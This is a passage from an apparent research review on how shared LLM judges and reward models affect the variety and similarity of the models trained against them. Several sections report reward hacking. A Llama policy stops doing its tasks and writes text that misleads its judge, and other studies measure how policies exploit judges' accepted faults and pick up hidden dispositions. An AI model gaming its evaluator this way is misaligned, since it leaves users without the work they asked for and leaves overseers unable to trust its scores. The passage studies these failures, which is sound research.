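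The effect reverses if each developer uses a copy of its own model as the judge and each copy prefers text familiar to its own model. The log-odds difference between the models is then multiplied by $\gamma$, so the same bias makes the models differ more. However, the HelpSteer result concerns human raters, and a language-model judge may prefer familiar text more or less strongly than they do.

Training doesn't necessarily erase the less familiar answers. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety in creative writing by asking a model for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. Much of the narrowing they observed therefore depends on how the user words the request.

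### Changing what training rewards

All these results depend on the objective, and developers can choose a different one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which pairs of answers a model learns from. Ordinary preference training contrasts the highest-scoring answer in a group with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO separates the good answers from the bad ones, then contrasts the most unusual good answer with the most common bad one, so the model learns to give good answers that it rarely gave before.

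In one test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked a Llama model to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They measured variety as the number of different names, cities or jobs divided by the number of valid answers, then averaged the three results. This average was 24% for the original model, 9% after the online form of DPO and 54% after the best version of DivPO, with little change in quality scores. In another test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. DivPO produced 74.6% more variety than DPO, while quality fell by 6.4%.

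Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, change the KL penalty instead. They point out that it does two jobs, since

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly, and the cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is larger when the policy produces outputs that the reference policy finds unlikely. The standard penalty gives both terms the weight $\beta$. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy a separate weight $\alpha$ (unrelated to the bias above), and the best policy becomes

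$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right).$$

Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, and the starting model finds both equally likely. After standard training at $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, it would do so 80% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use one technique and 40% use another, standard training leads the model to use the more popular technique 98% of the time, which hurts when only the less popular technique works.

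Slocum and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems by giving models up to 128 attempts at each. On the hard problems in one set, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% at 128 attempts and matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84. DPO was better on easy and medium problems, and quality declined when $\alpha$ was too high. Variety is therefore most useful when a model's first attempt is likely to fail, and developers who judge a model by that attempt may see only the loss in quality.

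GX-Chen and colleagues propose a third method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for good outputs and picks the most familiar good output as an anchor. It then raises the reward of every less familiar good output just enough to offset its lower starting probability. Under these rewards, the best policy gives all good outputs the same probability. When they repeated the experiment with 1 and 2 using MARA, many runs produced a nearly even mixture. On open-ended questions, MARA produced more varied wording than standard training, but no more variety in meaning. Its outputs also received higher scores from a second reward model than those from standard training.

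### Varied models can still be alike

All three methods aim to make a single model more varied, which is different from keeping two models apart. Return to the shared judge that gives one point each to X and Z. At $\beta = 0.25$, the formulas give these results:

| | Two attempts by one model match | An attempt by A matches one by B | Distance between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 21% | 0.50 |
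| Standard objective | 74% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.5 | 52% | 37% | 0.39 |
| MARA | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Standard training makes each model repetitive but leaves A and B very different. MARA gives each model an even mixture of X and Z, so the two models become identical. This mixture depends on the judge's scores and the threshold, not on the starting model, so any developer who uses the same judge and threshold gets the same mixture. Soft Preference Learning has a milder version of this effect because it multiplies the log-odds difference between the models by $\beta/\alpha$. DivPO would probably also bring A and B closer in this example by teaching A to use Z more often and B to use X more often.

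Someone who asks one agent several times would prefer MARA to the standard objective here, because the agent would try both good strategies. But MARA would not be preferable for someone who asks each agent once, because with MARA the two agents would make the same choice half the time instead of a quarter of the time. When the judge rewards only Y, Soft Preference Learning leaves the models slightly further apart than standard training does, at a distance of 0.09 instead of 0.03, because it lets both keep more of their other strategies.

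Research has mostly measured variety within one model, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* notes. *Artificial Hivemind* also measured similarity between models, and called for changes in training to preserve variety. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier paper never showed any such change would reduce the similarity it had found. The tests of DivPO, Soft Preference Learning and MARA answer only part of that objection, because they measured variety only within one model.

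A developer who wants an agent to differ from its competitors' agents may have to specify the difference. Dierking and colleagues propose an objective in which the developer decides how often each perspective should appear in a model's answers, and training maximizes the reward while staying close to that mixture. Within each perspective, the model still favours the answers that standard training would favour. If two developers used this method with the same judge but chose different mixtures, their models would differ in how often each perspective appeared. If both copied the same mixture from a published standard, the method would make their models more alike.

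## What a judge passes on to the agents it trains

In theory, training with a shared judge can make two models more or less alike, depending on what the judge rewards and how the models behave before training. Researchers could test this by training two models, A and B, with each of two judges, 1 and 2, and measuring how similar the four resulting policies are. If sharing a judge makes models more alike, A trained with judge 1 should resemble B trained with judge 1 more than it resembles B trained with judge 2.

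Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. A few studies have trained several starting models against several judges, but they compared the policies' scores, not how similar the policies were. Others held the starting model fixed. Hamidieh and colleagues, for example, trained policies from the same small Qwen model, using ten public reward models from different groups.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) also used many reward models to train one starting model, from the Tülu 3 family. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on its benchmark produced about equally good policies. But performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, so a judge that suits one developer's model may not suit another's. The length of training also matters, so comparing judges at a single point in training could mislead. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward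 Models* (2026), a policy trained with a fine-tuned judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained for the same time with an off-the-shelf judge.

### Three models and one teacher

Liu and colleagues used the widest range of starting models, training Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b. All three models learned to earn close to the maximum score of 9 from the judges that trained them. After training, gpt-oss-120b itself scored the models.

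When the training judge gave its score without reasoning first, the scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually collapsed for all three models, regardless of the training judge's size. When it reasoned first, the scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

The rise happened because the Llama policy had stopped doing the tasks and instead produced text that misled the judge into approving its answers. Liu and colleagues found this strategy throughout the 100 or so outputs they inspected, and rewriting the judge's instructions to guard against it didn't help. The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the policy scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3.

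The policies from the two Qwen models did not reach that level, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference in starting models. All three policies had the same incentive and scored well with their training judges, but only one learned a method that worked as well on GPT-4.1. Equal scores are also weak evidence of similarity, since two policies can both earn a 9 with texts that have nothing in common.

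Judges that seem interchangeable can train different policies. Two of the judges, both built on the same Qwen3 model, agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well (85.9 and 85.1, where 100 is perfect agreement). The first was trained on the teacher's written reasoning, and the second only on its scores. Policies trained with the second judge scored well with that judge but not with gpt-oss-120b.

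### How deeply a policy fools its judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used more judges but more closely related policies, two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It paired these policies with eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, in 12 combinations. The policies solved grade-school mathematics problems. The judge was given each problem and solution without the correct answer, and the reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was right.

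Wang measured how deeply a policy fooled its judge by

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0},$$

where FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $\text{FPR}_0$ is that share before training. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, $h$ is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Four of the judges trained both policies:

| Judge | $h$, smaller policy | $h$, larger policy | Correct answers, smaller policy | Correct answers, larger policy |
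|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 0 | 33% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.97 | 9% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.83 | 0.80 | 11% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.82 | 0.65 | 25% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.37 | 0.41 | 33% | 61% |

Switching policies under the same judge changed $h$ by at most 0.16, while switching from the strongest of these judges to the weakest raised it by more than 0.5. A judge's quality is measured here as the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Over all 12 combinations of judge and policy, policies tended to fool better judges less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is probably too narrow, because the combinations share judges and policies. Across model families, size alone was a poor guide to quality. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters,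 $h$ for the smaller policy was 0.37 with Qwen, 0.67 with Llama and 0.85 with OLMo.

Wang did not report whether the two policies failed on the same questions, but the accuracy figures put limits on the overlap. Before training, the larger policy was wrong on 39% of the test questions, so the two can't both have been wrong on more than 39%. After training with the weakest judge in the table, they were wrong on 91% and 57%, so both must have been wrong on at least 48%. Sharing a bad judge therefore increased the share of questions both got wrong. But two different bad judges would have had nearly the same effect. If the larger policy had trained with the Llama judge instead, the minimum would be 47%. The overlap grew because both policies got worse, and it would have grown even if neither tended to make the other's mistakes.

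The clearest sign that a judge passes its own habits to a policy is a small change in style. Under the Llama judge, the Qwen policies stopped marking their final answers with a row of hash signs and began to write "The answer is", a phrase common in Llama's answers. A shared judge might cause this kind of convergence in style, though here it occurred only between two models from one family.

The way a policy fools one judge doesn't always work on another. Wang gave the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly raised the Llama judge's rate of mistakes, while those that had fooled the two larger ones raised $h$ to between 0.07 and 0.36.

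*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a similar gap between approval and accuracy when a model trained on its own judgments. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. The paper repeated the test with models of three sizes. One round of training raised the share of wrong answers the judges accepted from 65%, 44% and 60% to 89%, 93% and 89%. The models' mistakes now passed at similar rates, but the models weren't necessarily making the same mistakes.

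### Which fault comes first

A judge can reward a fault only if the policy commits it, so two models with different habits may learn different faults from the same judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction. They define a fault's exposure as the number of times per training step that the policy should commit it and get away with it:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}.$$

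Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, 256 in their experiments, $\hat{p}$ is how often the untrained policy commits the fault, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a judge accepts fault P 60% of the time and fault Q 90% of the time, and two models have opposite habits:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| How often it commits P and Q | 2% and 0.5% | 0.5% and 2% |
| Exposure of P | 3.1 | 0.8 |
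| Exposure of Q | 1.2 | 4.6 |

Model A should learn P first and model B should learn Q, although they share a judge.

To test the prediction, Lyu and colleagues made versions of one Qwen2.5 model by planting 14 faults, such as answering with gibberish or claiming to be correct, at different rates. They then trained these versions against seven judges. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit at least one fault. The first fault it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. With one judge, versions with different planted habits learned different faults first.

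Training does not always end there, because GRPO reinforces only attempts that score above the group's average. Once P fills most of model A's attempts, the average acceptance rate is about 60%, so an occasional Q, accepted 90% of the time, scores above average and spreads. In model B, where Q came first, P scores below average and fades. Both models then end up with Q. Lyu and colleagues saw a rival fault replace the first one in three of the four runs where the judge accepted the rival more often. In the fourth, the policy had stopped producing the rival fault before it could spread.

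A model's starting habits may therefore determine which fault it learns first, while the judge's errors determine which one lasts. If so, models that share a judge could behave differently early in training and more alike later. This pattern fits the theoretical result that longer training weakens a starting preference, but researchers would miss it if they compared the models only early in training.

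The planted faults limit how far the result applies. Before planting, the base model had produced any of the 14 faults in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and versions without planted faults did not learn to exploit them within 300 steps. Models also exploited the faults only on hard problems, where an answer with a fault that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded one in its group and so gets a large advantage. A model that already solves most of its training tasks may therefore never learn a fault that a weaker model learns from the same judge.

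Lyu and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that better judges are harder to fool. Of two related judges, the one that was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the other was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept some of the planted faults, which ordinary answers almost never contain.

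### A more decisive tone

Judges can also pass on a speaking style that is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a Gemma model to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments at a time, each from an assigned position such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics, then compared them in pairs and learned from its own verdicts. Its preferences were reasonable by human standards. When people strongly preferred one of two arguments and the model gave a clear verdict, they agreed 93% of the time.

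During training, the model came to write in shorter sentences with more uses of "must" and "should", and it offered fewer concessions. Most of these changes went in the same direction whichever ethical position it was arguing for. Its moral judgment did not improve:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
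| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues repeated the training with invented dilemmas in place of the literary ones. About 69% of the style changes reappeared at nearly full strength, so the tone came mostly from the reward and not from the novels. This is some evidence that judges affect style more than data does, although the experiment changed only the questions, not example answers. It also used only one starting model and no outside judge. If several developers used judges that reward the same style, their agents might all come to sound this confident, but nobody has tested that.

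A judge has no direct influence over text it isn't given. The judge that Raj and colleagues built for their Indian-language model scored only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them. When they also rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores went up. Two agents that share such a judge could learn to write similar answers but still reach them in different ways. Training against the judge also made the model worse at answering in the language the user had asked for, a fault the judge missed even though it was visible in the answers.

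### A preference hidden in meaningless text

Judges have preferences that nobody chose to give them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama tend to favour words about agency, while those built on Gemma favour words about communion, and traced the difference to the base models. A developer might try to keep such preferences out of an agent by training it only on unrelated tasks.

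Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested an extreme version of this hope. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (1.7 billion), to write lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27. The judge was a copy of the model's starting version. Kim and Choi gave the judge a favourite animal, either through an instruction ("You love elephants") or by fine-tuning it on 400 examples. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to the list. The model never saw anything the judge wrote, and the lists were not allowed to contain the animals' names.

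Training changes a model for many reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite animal, so Kim and Choi ran every experiment in pairs. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but one judge preferred, say, otters and the other beavers. After 80 training steps, the researchers measured each model's preference margin, $B$, which is the average log-probability of "otter" minus that of "beaver" over 40 questions about favourite animals. The transfer is half the difference between the changes in the two runs:

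$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{otter judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{beaver judge}}\right).$$

In one set of Llama runs, the margin changed by −0.096 under the otter judge and −0.139 under the beaver judge. Both models moved toward beavers, but the one with the otter judge moved less, so $S$ was about 0.02 in the judge's direction. The shared movement was typically larger than the part due to the animal, and in most settings both models moved the same way. Two judges built on the same model can therefore have different favourites and still push a policy in much the same direction.

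Kim and Choi combined two models, two ways of creating the preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 settings, and excluded two because the untrained model broke the list rules too often. In 17 of the remaining 46, the preference reached the model at a false-discovery rate of 5%, and one more setting narrowly missed that threshold. Ten of the 17 remain under a stricter correction that allows for any dependence between the settings. No setting showed a reliable effect in the opposite direction.

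The effects were small. A value of 0.035 for $S$ means that the odds of one animal's name against the other's differed by about 7% between the two runs, and across the 18 settings the difference ranged from about 2% to 18%. The models' actual answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 settings and found a shift in the judge's direction in two, but neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

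To check what caused the transfer, they split each reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the part on which the judges differed. Removing this difference eliminated the transfer in both settings where they tried it, though the models still changed as much overall.

A judge's preference for otters can affect a list of nonsense words because it slightly changes the probabilities the judge assigns to strings. Judges favoured words that shared letters with their animal's name, and they also had a slight bias toward larger or smaller numbers, depending on the animal. Much of the number bias remained when a judge was told that it hated the animal, so merely mentioning the animal seems to have caused most of it.

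Whether the bias then reaches the policy depends on the policy too. For the first training step, Kim and Choi derive the approximation

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_c d(c)\,k(c),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the sum runs over the lists $c$ that the model wrote. The term $d(c)$ is half the difference between the advantages that the two judges' scores give a list, and $k(c)$ measures how much the preference for otters goes along with making that list more likely. Suppose two models write the same four lists but have different values of $k$:

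| List | $d$ | $k$, first model | $k$, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +0.1 | +1 | −2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of $d \times k$ | | +0.6 | 0 |

The same scores push the first model toward otters but do not shift the second. Real model families seem to differ in a similar way. When Kim and Choi measured $k$ for Llama and Qwen on the same lists, the two sets of values had an average correlation of only 0.04.

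They then swapped the judges, so that Qwen judged Llama and Llama judged Qwen. The judges' scores still showed the animal preference in 45 of the 46 settings, but no setting showed reliable transfer. Averaged over all 46, $S$ was 0.002 (95% interval from −0.001 to 0.005), compared with 0.016 when each model had its own judge. Larger judges, with 8 billion parameters, also did not pass on the preference in any of 16 tests, even when they came from the policy's own family. These results suggest that any transfer between families is much weaker, but they don't rule it out.

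Kim and Choi also replaced the animals with dispositions that a developer would want to avoid. When a copy of Qwen that liked harsh answers scored only lists of invented words, the model it was training became more likely to describe itself as harsh. Where such a disposition affected the model's choices between descriptions of itself, the shift was at most about one percentage point. In two of the 12 settings, the model's preference moved away from the judge's.

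This is fairly reassuring for developers whose models come from different families, because a shared judge would pass on a hidden preference of this kind mainly to models that started from the same weights as the judge. Preferences that show in the text may spread more easily, as when a Llama judge changed how Qwen models worded their final answers. Hidden preferences are a greater risk when a group of developers all start from the same open model and also use a copy of it as the judge.

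## Whether using several judges would restore variety

Developers could each use a different judge, or combine the scores of several. Both remedies depend on how different the judges are. If two judges reward the same mistakes, replacing one with the other changes little, and averaging their scores still rewards those mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with answers from 349 models and the other from 71. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

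Some agreement would happen by chance. On the smaller leaderboard, Helm, each question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual average was 60%. On the larger one, run by Hugging Face, most questions have nine wrong options, so random picking would produce only 12.7% agreement. The actual average was 42.3%.

Comparing pairs of models with each other is more informative than comparing them with random picking, since some wrong options would tempt anyone. Coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, that added about 13 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face. So ten developers who each chose the best judge from a different company could still end up with judges that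 make many of the same mistakes. Part of the accuracy effect may come from the questions, because the few that strong models miss may have an especially tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key.

The paper also used some models' answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had gotten wrong. In training, the same errors would reward a weak policy for copying the judge's mistakes and penalize a strong one for avoiding them.

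Comparing models of different accuracy needs a further adjustment, since two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues provide one in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure, CAPA, is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.65. If they agree 75% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.28. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would.

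Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity as measured by CAPA. Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

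Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their similarity measure, CAPA, doesn't adjust for question difficulty, and Jo and colleagues found that difficulty can explain much of the apparent excess agreement between models. But Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

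Developers might get a better model by choosing a judge unlike the model they are training. In one experiment, a small model labelled the training data for a larger one, and the larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The labels were answers to language tasks rather than rewards, so this may not hold for reinforcement learning.

### Judges that favour their own students

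A judge may also resemble the policy because a related model wrote the policy's training examples. Li, Sun and colleagues call the resulting bias *Preference Leakage* (2025). They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the three trained copies against one another.

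The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge than it does on average across the judges. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each prefer their own student in 60% of comparisons. Each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, for an average of 50%. Since 60 is a fifth more than 50, the leakage score is 20%.

| Teachers and judges | Leakage score |
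|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as teachers, close relatives as judges | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as teachers, older relatives as judges | 2.8% |

Whether two judges come from different companies is a poor guide to whether their preferences differ. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies, but neither favoured its own student over the other's, so replacing one with the other would have made little difference here. Replacing either with Gemini would have mattered more.

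Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini only as judges. The models chose between pairs of answers, and the students learned from those choices through DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, down from 23.6% when the models wrote the training text. Few studies compare the same models as authors and as judges, and this result supports the view that shared text matters more than shared preferences. But it covers only one student model, and DPO on a fixed set of pairs may pass on less from a judge than long reinforcement learning does.

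Much of the bias came from how the answers were written. In a later test, GPT-4o and Gemini had a leakage score of 17.5%. The score fell to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when the rewrite removed their formatting. The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from 82% of the time. A developer who trains an agent to imitate one model's text and then uses that model as a judge may therefore reinforce the style the agent has already copied.

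### Nine judges and two votes

If judges make many of the same mistakes, a panel of them provides less information than its size suggests. Suppose $n$ judges vote, each vote has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of votes has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

The average of $m$ independent votes has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

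$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

| Judges on the panel | Effective number, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.0 | 2.3 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the nine judges were worth 1.99 independent ones. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones.

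Choosing judges from different families barely helped. The correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. Using only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent votes to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. By a rough estimate, ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on these tasks.

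Agreement among the judges was also less reassuring than it looked. They gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. On the other three tests, including RewardBench, the best member beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. (A developer would need correct answers to know which judge was best.)

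To account for differences in difficulty, Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each judge's errors within the groups. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains only a small part of the correlation between judges' errors. Some items may be hard for language models in ways that human disagreement doesn't reveal, but a developer assembling a panel would have the same problem whatever the cause.

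### Similar errors, different values

These results mostly concern questions with a right answer, and the choice of judge may matter more when there is none. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. One developer had built two of the models with the same preference data, but the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

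Across 54 versions of the questions, the Gemma-based and Llama-based models differed by about 0.4 standard deviations in how they ranked words about agency (such as "success") and communion (such as "friends"). Statisticians usually call a difference of this size small to medium. The ten top-scoring answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based ones.

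The paper then describes new reward models trained from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between them narrowed early in training, then levelled off. Removing most of it took about 100,000 preference pairs, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and one based on Qwen. Judges trained on the same preferences can therefore still differ in what they favour. However, single words are a narrow test, and nobody has shown how much of this difference carries over to an agent that writes long answers or uses tools.

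Judges can make the same factual errors and still differ in values. When a question has a right answer, training pushes every model toward it, and the errors that remain are often on questions where the same wrong answer looks plausible to all of them. When several answers are acceptable, training doesn't push the models toward a single one, so smaller differences in their training can decide which answer each prefers. For example, two judges might both accept a refund agent's false claim that a bank transfer can't be reversed, but one might prefer the agent to offer the customer a choice of remedies, while the other might prefer it to sympathize.

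If developers switched to different judges, their agents might therefore differ in tone and in which acceptable strategy they prefer, but still make many of the same mistakes, which the critics worry about most.

### What happens when developers pool judges

Developers can also combine judges. Researchers tried this with reward models before large language-model judges became common in training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several reward models almost always worked better than using one. When the system picked the best of many answers, cautious ways of combining the scores prevented reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, they only reduced it, and preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

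In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how different the pooled models need to be. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into five reward models with different seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the tasks. The disagreement grew as reinforcement learning changed the policy's answers.

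This complicates Kohli's result, because judges that agree on ordinary text may disagree on the unusual text a policy produces when trained to please one of them. A benchmark could therefore overstate how similarly the judges would reward an agent. It also means developers who train their own judges could get some variety even if they all use the same preference data.

Pools of five reward models were harder to exploit than single ones, and pools of models from different pretraining runs worked better than pools from a single run. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused stock formats. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to errors that all the models in a pool shared, which averaging their scores can't cancel.

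A better method of combining votes might help. Majority voting treats each judge's vote as separate evidence, although two judges that nearly always agree should count for little more than one. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate how each pair of judges votes together and use those patterns to infer the right answer. In their most flexible model, the evidence for answer 1 over answer 0 is

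$$\log \frac{\Pr(Y=1 \mid J)}{\Pr(Y=0 \mid J)} = b + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k,$$

where $J_j$ is judge $j$'s vote (0 or 1), $a_j$ is the weight of that vote, $b_{jk}$ adjusts for judges $j$ and $k$ both voting 1, and $b$ is a constant. A weighted majority vote has no $b_{jk}$ terms. The method estimates all these numbers from the votes alone, without correct answers.

They tested it with six judges:

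| Task | Majority vote | Weighted majority vote | Model with dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Kohli got much worse results from standard methods. The more stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. One that used correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on another test. Kohli's conclusion that no weighting can overcome the judges' correlated errors is too strong. The effective number of judges describes a simple average, which can lose information contained in patterns of agreement. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with an extreme case. Every judge votes 1 half the time whatever the right answer is, so no single vote is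 informative. But the judges mostly vote together when the answer is 1 and split when it is 0, so a large enough panel reveals the answer almost perfectly.

Their main comparison, however, is with majority voting, not with the best single judge, which often beat the panel in Kohli's tests. Another method, *CARE*, is meant to separate real quality from influences that affect all the judges, such as a preference for long answers. *From Many Voices to One* describes an early version that reduced errors in the combined scores by up to 25%. These methods were designed to evaluate fixed answers. A policy in training would change its answers in response to the combined score, and the patterns of agreement among the judges might change as a result.

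Developers could instead try to make the judges' errors more independent by training each judge on different data. Cohen and colleagues show that, for simple classifiers, splitting a dataset in half and training one model on each half can give a better guarantee against joint errors than training a single model on everything and using it twice, though each model may be less accurate. Like retraining, splitting can't supply missing information. Suppose one kind of complaint makes up 1 in 5,000 cases, and developers have 10,000 examples. There is a 14% chance that the whole dataset contains no such complaint, in which case both halves lack it too.

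They also prove how much new random seeds can help when a model's answer depends mainly on its seed and would rarely change with a new dataset. If $q$ is the chance that one model gets a certain case wrong, and $\rho$ now stands for the chance that a new dataset changes an answer when the seed stays the same, then $k$ models all get the case wrong with probability at most

$$(2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k,$$

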